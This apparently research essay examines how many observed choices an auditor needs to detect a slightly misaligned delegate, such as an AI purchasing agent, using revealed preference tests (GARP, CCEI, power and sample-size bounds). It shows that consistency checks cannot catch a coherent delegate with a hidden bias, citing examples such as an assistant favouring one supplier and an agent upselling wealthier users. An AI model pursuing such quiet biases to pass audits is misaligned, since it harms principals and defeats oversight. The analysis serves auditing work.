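# How many observed decisions are needed to detect a slightly misaligned delegate

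## The delegate, the record of choices and the question

A delegate is a person or computer system that makes choices on someone else's behalf, such as a broker who trades for a client or an AI agent that books a traveller's flights. The delegate acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose preferences are the standard for judging those choices. An auditor checking whether a delegate meets that standard may have little evidence except a record of the options available on each occasion, called a menu, and the option the delegate chose from each menu. If the delegate's aims are far from the principal's, a short record will usually reveal the difference. It is harder to determine how long the record must be when their aims differ only slightly.

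*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that classic principal–agent models in economics assume the principal already knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. The practical need to detect misaligned delegates is growing. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe software agents, built on large language models, that already make decisions for people, from purchases to travel plans.

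*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) describes a setup that suits an audit. An AI repeatedly chooses for a human from varying menus while an analyst watches. The analyst sees only the AI's choices in what Suleymanov calls the field setting, but also sees the human's own choices from the menus in the laboratory setting.

A delegate can be misaligned without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) treats a personal AI agent as a measured function from context and prices to recommendations, and does not assume that it has intentions or even a utility function. The misalignment it studies is a statistical pattern: the agent recommends more expensive products, on average, to users whose data suggest that they are rich, though nobody asked it to. A divergence can also start with the principal. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and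 Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out had they thought of it. The record of choices looks the same in either case, so an auditor can look for the divergence without knowing its cause.

### What choices reveal

Economists use revealed preference, a method Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, to infer preferences from choices. If someone chose one option when another was available, the method infers that they preferred the one they chose. Researchers have begun to apply this method to language models. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely it thinks various outcomes are and what it would decide, then compute the utilities that would best explain its decisions.

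It takes at least two choices to produce a contradiction. The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) requires that a chooser who ever takes x when y is available never takes y when x is available. In consumer theory, the menu is a budget, the set of baskets of goods that a given income can buy at given prices, and "available" means affordable.

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives a numerical example of a violation. The version here uses pens and notebooks as the two goods and multiplies the quantities by ten. An office buyer spends $10 a week. In week 1 a pen costs 50 cents and a notebook costs $1, and the buyer buys 4 pens and 8 notebooks. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and the buyer buys 10 pens and no notebooks.

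| | Cost of 4 pens and 8 notebooks | Cost of 10 pens |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 prices | $10 (bought) | $5 |
| Week 2 prices | $8 | $10 (bought) |

In week 1 the buyer could have bought the ten pens for half the money but took the mixed basket, which reveals a preference for the mixed basket. In week 2 the buyer could have bought the mixed basket for $8 but took the pens, which reveals the opposite preference. No fixed ranking of baskets can produce both purchases, provided that the buyer always has some use for leftover money.

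With more than two goods, a buyer can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x without any pair of choices clashing. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) covers these longer cycles by requiring that, if a chain of choices of any length reveals x to be at least as good as y, the buyer never takes y when x would have cost strictly less. The word "strictly" allows a buyer who is indifferent between two baskets to take either. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, note that with only two goods every GARP violation contains a WARP violation, so two weeks of pens and notebooks are enough for an illustration.

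GARP matters because of a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, open their survey with it. If a record of purchases passes GARP, the buyer could have been maximising some utility function, one that is continuous and rises with the quantities bought. If the record fails, no such function can account for it. Utility here is just a number for each basket, higher for better ones. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give the equivalent condition in algebra. Write p for the prices and x for the basket on each occasion. The data pass GARP exactly when one can find, for every occasion t, a utility level U and a positive number λ (roughly, the value of an extra dollar) such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

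U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × [cost of x(s) at prices p(t) − cost of x(t) at prices p(t)].

For the office buyer, the two inequalities are U(2) − U(1) ≤ −5λ(1) and U(1) − U(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5λ(1) − 2λ(2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Afriat's theorem makes GARP a complete test of whether some stable preference, no matter which, could have produced the record. A delegate that made every purchase to enrich one supplier could pass with a perfect score. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) distinguish whether an AI's recommendations are rational from whether they agree with the preferences of the person who receives them. In their model, the AI may misread a menu before choosing from it, so several preference rankings can fit the same recommendations. An AI can therefore recommend exactly what its user would have picked every time, even if its recommendations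 come from a different ranking.

### Grading a violation

A record fails GARP if it contains a single violation, so economists usually also report how close it comes to passing. The standard measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), also due to Afriat. Economists compute it by multiplying every budget by a common factor e and counting a rejected basket as affordable only if it fits within the reduced budget. The CCEI is the highest e, up to 1, at which no violations remain.

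In the office example, the week 2 comparison requires $8 out of $10. Any e below 0.8 removes that comparison and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 0.8.

Researchers disagree about what a CCEI of 0.8 means. In many applied papers, it means that the buyer wastes 20% of income. Echenique objects that the saving depends on how the purchases are rearranged. Buying both baskets at week 2 prices would have cost $18 instead of $20, a saving equal to 20% of one week's budget. Buying each basket in the other week would have cost $13, a saving of 35% of the total. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, see no difficulty in interpreting the index as long as each basket is kept with its own prices. On their reading, which is precise and narrower than "wasted income", a CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function exists under which every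 basket the buyer chose is at least as good as any basket more than 5% cheaper.

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry had children and undergraduates choose between bags of chips and boxes of juice from 11 menus. The average index was 0.93 for seven-year-olds, 0.96 for eleven-year-olds and 0.94 for undergraduates, against 0.65 for simulated choosers who picked uniformly at random. Hal Varian suggested 0.95 as a tolerable score, and the seven-year-olds and undergraduates fell just short of it on average.

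Another of Echenique's examples has two buyers, each with two conflicting sets of tastes. One buyer acts on the second set in one period out of ten and the other in every second period, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. The index depends on how severe the contradictions are and can fail to reflect how often the buyer strays, which is often what an auditor of a nearly aligned delegate wants to know.

### Size and power

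A test is a rule that decides from a record of choices whether to reject the delegate as misaligned. Its size is the chance that it rejects an aligned delegate, and its power is the chance that it rejects a misaligned one.

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) defines the size of a test as the largest chance of a wrongful rejection across everything that the hypothesis under test allows. It defines power for one particular alternative. A test therefore has a single size, but its power varies with the alternative and is high against a delegate that chooses wildly and low against one that is nearly right. A statement of a test's power is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

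Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a shopper whose purchases on ten grocery trips, at ten sets of prices, satisfy every revealed preference condition. The shopper may be rational, or ten trips may be too few to reveal an inconsistency, much as a student who guesses at random can pass a ten-question exam. If choices contain no random error, a GARP test never rejects a consistent shopper, so its size is zero and the only uncertainty is about its power.

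Economists have usually measured that power against a shopper who picks at random from everything the budget allows, a convention Demuynck and Hjertstrand trace to Stephen Bronars's work in 1987. That benchmark is sensible for testing irrationality, but it suits slight misalignment poorly because a delegate with a small lean toward one supplier behaves very differently from a random chooser. An alignment audit also tests a much narrower hypothesis. GARP allows any stable preference, whereas the audit allows only the principal's, so the auditor needs some independent knowledge of what the principal prefers.

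### Three measures of a slight divergence

Gauthier and colleagues ask how many observations an analyst needs to detect, with high probability, a consumer who deviates from rationality by some amount ε. To answer the same question for delegates, we must first specify what ε measures. At least three measures are possible, and they can rank the same two delegates in opposite orders.

**Distance between choice rules.** A choice rule assigns a choice to every menu. Gauthier and colleagues measure the distance between two rules by taking the straight-line distance between the baskets they assign to the same budget and averaging it over the budgets the analyst might sample. This suits divisible goods, where each of a delegate's choices can be wrong by a little or a lot. The distance depends on the units of the goods and on which budgets might be sampled.

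The **disagreement rate (d)** is the share of decisions in which the delegate chooses differently from the principal. Ellis and Huang report its complement, the match rate. In their experiment, 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries, and AI agents tried to predict each person's choices in 13 new pairs. Agents that saw the person's earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, and agents that saw only the person's written instructions matched 71%, so d was 26% and 29% respectively. For the agents that saw earlier choices, d was about 1% on easy questions and 31% on hard ones. A delegate's disagreement rate therefore depends on the mix of menus the auditor uses.

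**Welfare loss (W)** is the average value per decision that the principal loses through the divergence. It is usually what the principal cares about, and it is the hardest to observe because it requires knowing which option was better and by how much.

A delegate that always buys 1% too much of one good never picks exactly the principal's basket, so its d is 100%, even though the distance is small and the loss may be trivial. Another delegate might match the principal 999 times and empty the account on the thousandth occasion, which gives it a d of 0.1%.

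Suleymanov's model makes a related distinction between an AI's compliance and its alignment. Compliance is the probability that the AI follows the human's preferences. Otherwise it acts on its own preferences, and alignment is how closely those match the human's. A small shift in the preferences of a perfectly aligned AI probably does the human little harm, however compliant the AI is, but a small drop from perfect compliance can do a lot of harm if the AI's own preferences are very different from the human's.

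### The purchasing assistant

A simple example makes these differences exact. It is invented, and its figures follow by arithmetic from the assumptions below.

A purchasing assistant repeatedly chooses between option A, which always comes from the same supplier, and option B, which comes from a competitor. Let v be the value of A minus the value of B to the principal, including price, quality, delivery and anything else the principal cares about. Across decisions, v is uniformly distributed on [−1, 1]. The principal would take A whenever v is above 0. The assistant favours A's supplier by adding a small bonus b, between 0 and 1, to the value of A, so it takes A whenever v + b is above 0.

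The two part ways only when v lies between −b and 0. There the principal would take B and the assistant takes A. That interval has length b out of a total length of 2, so

d = b/2.

When they disagree, the principal loses the amount by which B was better, which is anything from 0 to b with equal likelihood and b/2 on average. Multiplying by the chance of disagreement gives

W = (b/2) × (b/2) = b²/4.

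| Bias b | Disagreement rate d | Welfare loss W per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.000001 |

If one unit of value is $100, a bias of 0.02 gives the favoured supplier a $2 head start. The assistant then picks the wrong option once in a hundred purchases. Each mistake costs $1 on average, or one cent per purchase overall.

With two options, scoring A as 1 and B as 0, the average gap between the choice rules equals d, so it adds no new information. The welfare loss W, by contrast, scales with the square of the bias b. Cutting b to a tenth cuts d to a tenth and W to a hundredth, because a small bias changes only the decisions in which the principal was nearly indifferent. Demuynck and Hjertstrand cite a similar remark by Varian, that for most purposes nearly optimal behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour.

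That reassurance depends on how an assistant diverges from the principal. Suppose a second assistant has no bias toward any supplier but, in a random 1% of decisions, takes the option the principal likes less. Both assistants then disagree with the principal 1% of the time, so an auditor who only counted disagreements would give them the same score. But the second assistant's mistakes fall on large gaps as often as on small ones, and the average size of v, ignoring its sign, is 1/2. Its loss is therefore 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005 per decision, fifty times that of the biased assistant.

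The biased assistant is also consistent. It always takes the option with the higher total after the bonus is added, so its choices never form a cycle. An auditor who had only the assistant's record and a GARP test would pass it, however many purchases the record contained.

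## What a delegate's own consistency can reveal

A chooser with no stable preferences can pass a GARP test if the budgets offer few chances for a contradiction. Economists have several ways to tell whether a pass is informative, and these show how much an auditor can learn from a delegate's choices alone.

### The random shopper

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed the benchmark that most later work uses. The analyst keeps the budgets in the record but replaces each real choice with a basket drawn uniformly at random from the budget line, the set of baskets that use up the whole income. The analyst generates many such random records and checks each against GARP. The share that fail is the test's power against a random shopper.

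In the office buyer's two weeks of pens and notebooks, the two budget lines cross at 6⅔ pens and 6⅔ notebooks. The purchases clash only if the buyer takes fewer than 6⅔ pens in week 1, when pens are cheap, and fewer than 6⅔ notebooks in week 2, when notebooks are cheap. A random buyer does each a third of the time, so the chance of a clash is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%. Eight random buyers in nine would pass, so passing this test means very little. With ten weeks, five at each set of prices, the chance of at least one clash rises to 75%.

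Andreoni and colleagues applied the benchmark to two experiments. In the altruism experiment, people divided tokens between themselves and someone else at varying rates of exchange. Random choosers would have violated GARP 75% of the time, but only 9% of participants did. In the risk experiment, people chose gambles by trading the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Random choosers would have violated GARP 91% of the time, and 44% of participants did.

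Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, combined the two kinds of figure into one, using a measure that Reinhard Selten had developed for theories that predict a range of outcomes:

predictive success = share of real choosers who pass − share of random choosers who pass.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that real people do no better than random choosers. The altruism experiment scores 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66, and the risk experiment scores 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47.

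Scores from household data can be much lower. *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) derives confidence intervals for the measure and applies them to 671 Spanish households, each observed for eight quarters. GARP scored 0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.033. Demuynck's figures imply that about 92% of the households passed, but about 90% of random shoppers would have passed too, probably because relative prices moved too little for the budgets to cross often.

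### Choosers who are not uniformly random

Real people rarely choose uniformly at random. If their choices cluster far from the points where budgets cross, a test can have high power by Bronars's measure and still miss the inconsistencies they are likely to show. Bronars also tried a version in which the random spending shares centre on the shares people actually chose. On the altruism budgets, this version lowers the estimated power from 75% to 44%.

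Andreoni and colleagues also use a bootstrap, a method that builds artificial data by resampling real data. For each budget, they draw a choice that some participant actually made, then combine these choices into a synthetic person. The synthetic people violated GARP 77% of the time in the altruism experiment and 75% in the risk experiment, whereas under uniformly random choices the violation rate was higher in the risk experiment.

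Even these synthetic people may be too erratic. Someone who keeps every token and someone who always splits evenly are each consistent, but a synthetic person who combines their choices may not be. A weighted version of the bootstrap therefore draws mostly from participants whose other choices were similar. As Andreoni and colleagues tighten the weighting, the violation rate in the altruism experiment falls from 73% to 36% and then to 15%. I think this is bad news for audits of slight misalignment, because the more closely the alternative resembles a sensible chooser, the less often the test detects it.

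The Afriat Power Index, which the same paper introduces, measures how close a consistent record came to failing. It reverses the CCEI by expanding the budgets until a violation appears. Suppose the office buyer takes 10 pens and 5 notebooks in week 1, then 5 pens and 10 notebooks in week 2. Each basket would have cost $12.50 in the other week, so the budgets must grow by a quarter before a violation appears, and the index is 1.25. A buyer who took 8 pens and 6 notebooks, then 6 pens and 8 notebooks, would score 1.10. A score near 1 means the buyer passed a demanding test.

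Andreoni and colleagues suggest that an analyst who accepts a CCEI of 0.95 as consistent enough should also accept a power index of up to 1.05 as demanding enough. By that standard, 82% of the people in the altruism experiment faced a stringent test and passed, 2% seriously violated GARP, and 16% faced a test too weak to be informative. In the risk experiment, the shares were 75%, 15% and 10%. One weakness of the power index is that a single pair of budgets crossing near the choices can produce a good score even if all the other budgets are uninformative.

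### A shopper who is only partly random

Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, offers the closest thing in this literature to a test against small departures. The alternative is a shopper who spends most of the budget as observed and allocates only a fraction λ (lambda) of it at random. For each good,

simulated share of spending = (1 − λ) × observed share + λ × random share.

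λ = 0 gives the original record and λ = 1 gives Bronars's random shopper. Raising λ in steps from 0 to 1 produces a power curve instead of a single number.

Hjertstrand drew these curves for the altruism experiment, in which one group faced 8 budgets and another 11, and for a later giving experiment with 50 budgets per person. The table gives the power for the median participant.

| Fraction of spending that is random | 8 budgets | 11 budgets | 50 budgets |
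|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 20% | 0% | 24% | 43% |
| 50% | 21% | 38% | 99% |
| 100% | 74% | 94% | 100% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable because the 8- and 11-budget figures cover only people who satisfied GARP. Most people in the 50-budget experiment violated it, so Hjertstrand relaxed the test for each person by that person's own CCEI. Even so, a design that detects a fully random shopper three times in four has no power, for the median participant, to detect one who spends a fifth of the money at random.

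More budgets usually help, but they did not in every version, because power also depends on where a chooser's preferences lie. Hjertstrand also centred the random part on each person's observed shares, so that the simulated shopper's average spending matched the real one's. With 11 budgets, the median power was then zero even when all the spending was random. Many people in the altruism experiment chose extremes, such as keeping everything, and random shares centred on an extreme stay there.

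### The price of forgiving small violations

Analysts tend to accept any CCEI above some threshold, to avoid rejecting a chooser for one trivial slip. *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency* (Sippel, 1996) measured how often random choices pass such a threshold, using 1,000 random records for each of three data sets: a laboratory experiment, purchases in a token economy, and US aggregate consumption. Almost 90% of the random records passed at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 97% passed at 0.90.

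The loss of power is not always so large. In Andreoni and colleagues' figures for random choosers, lowering the threshold to 0.95 reduces power from 75% to 59% for the altruism budgets and from 91% to 80% for the risk budgets. Those experiments had only two goods and budgets that crossed at sharp angles, so random choices often produced serious violations, whereas Sippel's random records mostly contained mild ones. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a threshold means the same thing in different designs.

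The CCEI thresholds in use have little justification. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, note that researchers use 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and that Hal Varian admitted to picking 0.95 for mainly sentimental reasons. They propose a test that derives its threshold from the consumer's own data. It keeps each budget but shuffles the proportions in which the consumer bought the goods, so the mix bought in March might be paired with July's prices. If the consumer chose at random, the CCEI of the true record should be typical of the CCEIs of the shuffled records. If it is higher than nearly all of them, the analyst rejects randomness.

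This reverses the burden of proof, since the consumer is now presumed to choose at random until the data show otherwise. Cherchye and colleagues prove that, as observations accumulate, the test becomes certain to recognise a consumer who approximately maximises utility. A pass would give an auditor useful evidence that the delegate has stable preferences, but the delegate would pass whatever those preferences were.

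### Why a coherent delegate always passes

All of these measures describe a consistency test's power to detect a chooser who is somewhat erratic. The test has no power to detect a delegate that consistently pursues the wrong goal, however many choices the auditor collects.

A delegate cannot violate GARP if it always picks the affordable basket that ranks highest on a utility function, and if more of each good ranks higher. If it chose basket 1 when basket 2 was affordable, basket 1 ranks at least as high as basket 2. Likewise, if it chose each basket in a chain when the next was affordable, the first basket ranks at least as high as the last. A GARP violation would also require the delegate to have chosen the last basket when the first cost strictly less. But then it could have bought the first basket with something extra, so the last must rank strictly above the first, which is a contradiction.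 The proof holds for any number of choices, no matter whose utility function the delegate maximizes.

Suppose a principal wants the office to spend half its budget on pens and half on notebooks at any prices. The utility function log(pens) + log(notebooks) produces this behaviour. The delegate's function is 0.51 × log(pens) + 0.49 × log(notebooks), so it spends 51% on pens. At week 1 prices the principal would buy 10 pens and 5 notebooks, while the delegate buys 10.2 pens and 4.9 notebooks, assuming the shop sells fractions. Both have a CCEI of exactly 1 after any number of purchases, as would a delegate that spent 99% on pens.

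A more sophisticated consistency test, even one that allows for noise, could not do better. The hypothesis under test is that *some* stable preference explains the choices, which is true of the misaligned delegate. A test with a size of 5% therefore rejects this delegate at most 5% of the time, no more often than an auditor who rejected 5% of delegates at random.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes consistency checks as an inexpensive way to evaluate and train language models, since they require no correct answers or human feedback. An evaluator can invent budgets, ask the model to choose, and penalise it by 1 minus the CCEI. But Andrews stresses the same limit, that a model could satisfy every axiom with well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function when "both could be terrible". The penalty is meant to complement other evaluation methods.

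### Mixed and unstable preferences

Consistency tests can catch a delegate whose preferences change from one choice to the next, such as one that serves the principal on some days and a supplier on others, as in Suleymanov's model of imperfect compliance. If the two sets of preferences are far apart, a short record of choices may expose the delegate, as two purchases did for the original office buyer.

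If the two sets of preferences are close, the contradictions are tiny. Suppose the delegate spends 50% on pens in week 1 and 51% in week 2. The swapped prices from the original example produce no violation, because the budgets cross far from both baskets. A violation appears only if the prices hardly change. Suppose instead that pens rise by 1%, from 50 to 50.5 cents, and notebooks fall by 1%, from $1 to 99 cents. The week 1 basket, 10 pens and 5 notebooks, still costs exactly $10 in week 2. The week 2 basket, about 10.10 pens and 4.95 notebooks, would have cost $9.999 in week 1, so the choices violate GARP by a tenth of a cent. If the two prices had moved by more than 2% in these directions, there would have been no violation.

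The CCEI of this record is 1, even though GARP fails. At week 2 prices, the week 1 basket costs exactly the week 2 budget, so even the slightest cut to that budget removes the comparison and breaks the cycle. Andrews warns of this flaw and proves that it disappears, with probability one, if the evaluator draws prices at random from a continuous range and the chooser spends the full budget. Even then, the violation would be far too small to bring the CCEI below a threshold of 0.99, let alone 0.95.

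Consistency checks can also expose a stable bias if the auditor declares some feature of the options irrelevant. Suppose the purchasing assistant's principal does not care which company sells a product. The auditor offers the assistant a choice between product X from the favoured supplier and product Y from a competitor, then offers the same two products with the suppliers swapped. Let v be the value of X minus the value of Y. The assistant takes X the first time if v + b is above 0, and the second time if v − b is above 0. It switches products whenever v lies between −b and b. If v is spread evenly over [−1, 1], this happens in a share b of the swapped pairs, or 2% of them when b is 0.02.

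Those flips are contradictions only if X is the same option whoever sells it. If "X from supplier A" and "X from supplier B" count as different goods, the assistant is perfectly consistent. So the auditor still needs to know something about the principal, namely that they are indifferent to the supplier's name. This is much easier to find out than the principal's full set of preferences, which makes tests of this kind attractive where they apply.

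### How consistent language models are

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known GARP study of a language model, which is now mainly of historical interest. They gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to allocate in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews reports that the average CCEI exceeded 0.997 in every area, higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

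The score of 0.997 does not establish nearly perfect rationality, because it depends heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues used two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. On the two-good altruism budgets, people averaged 0.998. In an experiment with three goods and 50 budgets, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), which uses that experiment to test a forecasting model, also cites evidence that the index is highly sensitive to how researchers design the measurement. Andrews accepts that Chen and colleagues' tests had enough power for their purpose but expects richer settings to be more demanding. Such settings are easy to create for a model that can answer thousands of questions.

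Later work has found more inconsistency, some of it caused by prompt changes that ought not to matter. According to Andrews's survey, Wen found in 2025 that assigning a model a persona such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Tak and colleagues found in 2026 that models widely violated the standard axioms of choice under risk, but less so when they reasoned more before answering. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, since an economist and a biotechnologist have no obvious reason to want the same things. I think that is right for a test of rationality. But when a delegate works for a single principal under many different prompts, an auditor has reason to test across them as well, because the principal is harmed if the choices change.

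In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) examined which changes matter. They gave twelve models menus of investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and required a one-token answer such as "A" or "B". In one example, the choice is between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%.

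For models whose inner workings are open to inspection, Buchanan and Foster did not have to infer the strength of a preference from repeated choices. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. For two options,

probability of A ÷ probability of B = exp[(score of A − score of B) ÷ temperature],

where temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe human choice, with the scores standing for utilities that nobody can observe. In an open model, the researcher can read them directly. For closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Buchanan and Foster estimated the utilities from many sampled answers, as one would for people.

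They then checked six properties of the choices. The models did almost perfectly on three that concern the substance of a menu. They preferred more return and less risk, responded smoothly to gradual changes, and ranked investments without cycles. They did worst on two that concern presentation. Moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it. So could adding a third investment strictly worse than one of the first two, which should not affect how those two compare.

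These effects mostly changed how strongly a model preferred an option without changing the ranking, so they showed up in choices only when the model was close to indifferent. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 scores A 4 points above B. It picks A 98% of the time, and still 97% of the time if moving A down the list lowers its score by 0.4 points. But if A leads by only 0.2 points, the same move lowers the probability of picking A from 55% to 45%, so the model now usually picks B.

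A slight bias toward a supplier also has its effect when the delegate is nearly indifferent, so an auditor could easily confuse it with a preference for the first position. If the favoured supplier's product always appeared first, the two would look exactly the same. Varying the order of the products distinguishes them. However, the results come from forced one-token answers, which leave no room for reasoning, and Tak and colleagues' findings suggest that a model which deliberates before buying may be steadier.

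Buchanan and Foster's other results show the zero-power problem in real systems. Every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied by developer, so the same menu led to materially different portfolios. They also retrained an open model toward preset risk attitudes, and its choices matched the targets closely. A cautious model and a bold one can both rank investments without cycles, so a client who wanted the cautious one could not tell from a consistency score which was managing the money.

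## Sample sizes for consistency tests

Each power figure so far describes one kind of chooser, such as a shopper who spends a fifth of the budget at random. A chooser who errs in some other way might be easier or harder to catch. Gauthier and colleagues look for a sample size large enough to detect any chooser at least a distance ε from rationality. To find one, they assume that small changes in prices or income cause only small changes in what the chooser buys.

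### Why smooth choices are predictable

The chooser in their model follows a fixed rule that assigns a basket to every combination of prices and income. The same budget always produces the same basket. Chance enters only through the budgets, which the analyst draws independently from some distribution. The rule must also obey a speed limit, known as a Lipschitz condition:

distance between two baskets ≤ L × distance between the two budgets,

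where the analyst knows the constant L.

Suppose the price of a pen varies between 50 cents and $1.50 while everything else stays fixed, and the office buyer's purchases change by at most 10 pens for each dollar change in price. If the buyer takes 6 pens at 80 cents, they must take between 5.9 and 6.1 at 81 cents. If an analyst has seen a purchase at every multiple of 10 cents, every price in the range is within 5 cents of an observed one. The buyer's true rule is therefore always within half a pen of the purchase at the nearest observed price, and so is any other rule that fits the observations and changes by at most 10 pens per dollar. The two rules can differ by at most one pen at any price, and by at most half a pen on average.

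Suppose the buyer is irrational, and every rational rule differs from the buyer's by more than half a pen on average. Every rule that fits the eleven observations is within half a pen of the buyer's on average, so no rational rule can fit them, and the buyer fails the test. Gauthier and colleagues' main proof has the same structure.

The number of budgets required grows exponentially with the number of prices that can vary. To keep the same spacing, the analyst needs 11 × 11 = 121 budgets with two prices and 11⁴ = 14,641 with four.

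### Learnability

Learning theorists have generalized this argument. A class of rules is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if some algorithm can take a finite sample of choices and, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule whose average error on new budgets is below ε. The required sample size may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) stress in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* that predicting new choices is harder than explaining old ones. Afriat's theorem supplies a utility function for any record that passes GARP, but that function may be useless for predicting the next purchase. They recount a 2006 result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra. If the buyer's utility function can be anything that rises with the quantities bought, no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions for every distribution of budgets, however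 much data it has. A finite sample is enough if the utility functions also satisfy a condition that limits jumps in demand.

Beigman and Vohra measured the flexibility of a class of rules by its fat-shattering dimension. Roughly, this is the largest number of budgets at which rules in the class can go high or low, by some margin γ, in every possible combination. When this dimension is infinite, even a million observed purchases may not help predict the next one.

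This number is finite because L limits how fast choices can change as the budget changes. For any two budgets, some combination requires a high choice at one and a low choice at the other, so the two must be at least γ/L apart. Only finitely many budgets that far apart fit in a bounded range of prices and incomes. With ℓ goods there are ℓ prices and one income, so the number that fit grows as (L/γ)^(ℓ+1).

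### The required number of budgets

Putting this count into Beigman and Vohra's learning theorem gives Gauthier and colleagues' Lemma 1. The number of budgets that suffices to learn the chooser's rule is

n = O( (1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)] ).

The O means the formula omits a constant multiplier. If purchases stay the same when all prices and income double, only prices relative to income matter, and the exponent ℓ + 1 falls to ℓ.

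If L and the missing constant are both 1 and the smaller exponent is used, the formula gives about 5.3 million budgets for four goods with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. Increasing confidence by reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only about 460 budgets. Increasing precision by halving ε multiplies the total by 108, with a factor of 64 coming from the powers of ε and the rest from the logarithm.

Write n(ε, δ) for the smallest sample that suffices. Three theorems then follow, depending on which two quantities the analyst fixes.

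| Theorem | The analyst fixes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | ε and δ | With n ≥ n(ε, δ) budgets, power is at least 1 − δ against every chooser more than ε from rationality |
| 3.2 | ε and n | Power is at least 1 − δ(ε, n), where δ(ε, n) is the lower limit of the δ for which n(ε, δ) ≤ n |
| 3.3 | n and δ | Power is at least 1 − δ against every chooser further away than ε(n, δ), the lower limit of the ε for which n(ε, δ) ≤ n |

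In all three, the test has size zero. Theorem 3.3 is the most useful for an auditor who already has a record and wants to know how small a departure it could reveal. If n follows the bound for four goods, the smallest detectable ε is proportional to n^(-1/6), ignoring the logarithm, so ten times as much data would reduce it by only about a third.

The proof requires every rule that fits the data to be close to the truth. Learnability as defined above is weaker, since it requires only one algorithm that predicts well. The pen example shows why the stronger property holds for smooth rules. The guarantee strictly covers only a test that enforces the speed limit L, which an ordinary GARP test does not, although Gauthier and colleagues treat the two tests as the same when the hypothesis is utility maximisation. A record can pass GARP because some utility function fits it, even if that function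 would make purchases jump faster than L allows.

### What the simulation found

Gauthier and colleagues also used simulations to measure how many budgets their tests need. They started with 500 Cobb-Douglas buyers, who spend a fixed share of their budget on each of four goods, as the principal in the earlier example spent half on pens. They then changed each buyer's purchases in a way that no utility function can explain.

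The disturbance breaks a property called Slutsky symmetry. Suppose the price of pens rises by one cent and the buyer receives just enough extra money to compensate. For a utility maximiser, the resulting change in notebook purchases equals the change in pen purchases when the price of notebooks rises by one cent instead, with the same kind of compensation. In the simulation, ε is the total size of the asymmetry, and total spending still equals income.

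Prices ranged from 0.01 to 10 and incomes from 1 to 6, which is more variation than real data usually contain, so the tests had favourable conditions. For each ε from 0.02 to 0.25, in steps of 0.01, the researchers found the smallest number of budgets at which a test rejected at least 90% of the time. They did this for four hypotheses:

- **Utility maximisation**, the hypothesis that GARP tests.
- **Homotheticity**, under which a richer buyer facing the same prices buys the same goods in the same proportions.
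- **Weak separability**, under which the ranking of baskets within one group of goods, such as stationery, does not depend on what else the buyer has. An exact test is computationally intractable, so they checked only some necessary conditions.
- **Expected utility**, under which the buyer weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. This case had two equally likely outcomes.

They summarised the results for each hypothesis with a line, log n = β₀ + β₁ × log ε. The sample sizes below are calculated from those lines.

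| Hypothesis | β₀ | Slope β₁ | n at ε = 0.25 | n at ε = 0.02 | Effect on n of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 2.645 | −0.457 | 27 | 84 | × 1.37 |
| Homotheticity | 2.372 | −0.014 | 11 | 11 | × 1.01 |
| Weak separability | 2.086 | −0.336 | 13 | 30 | × 1.26 |
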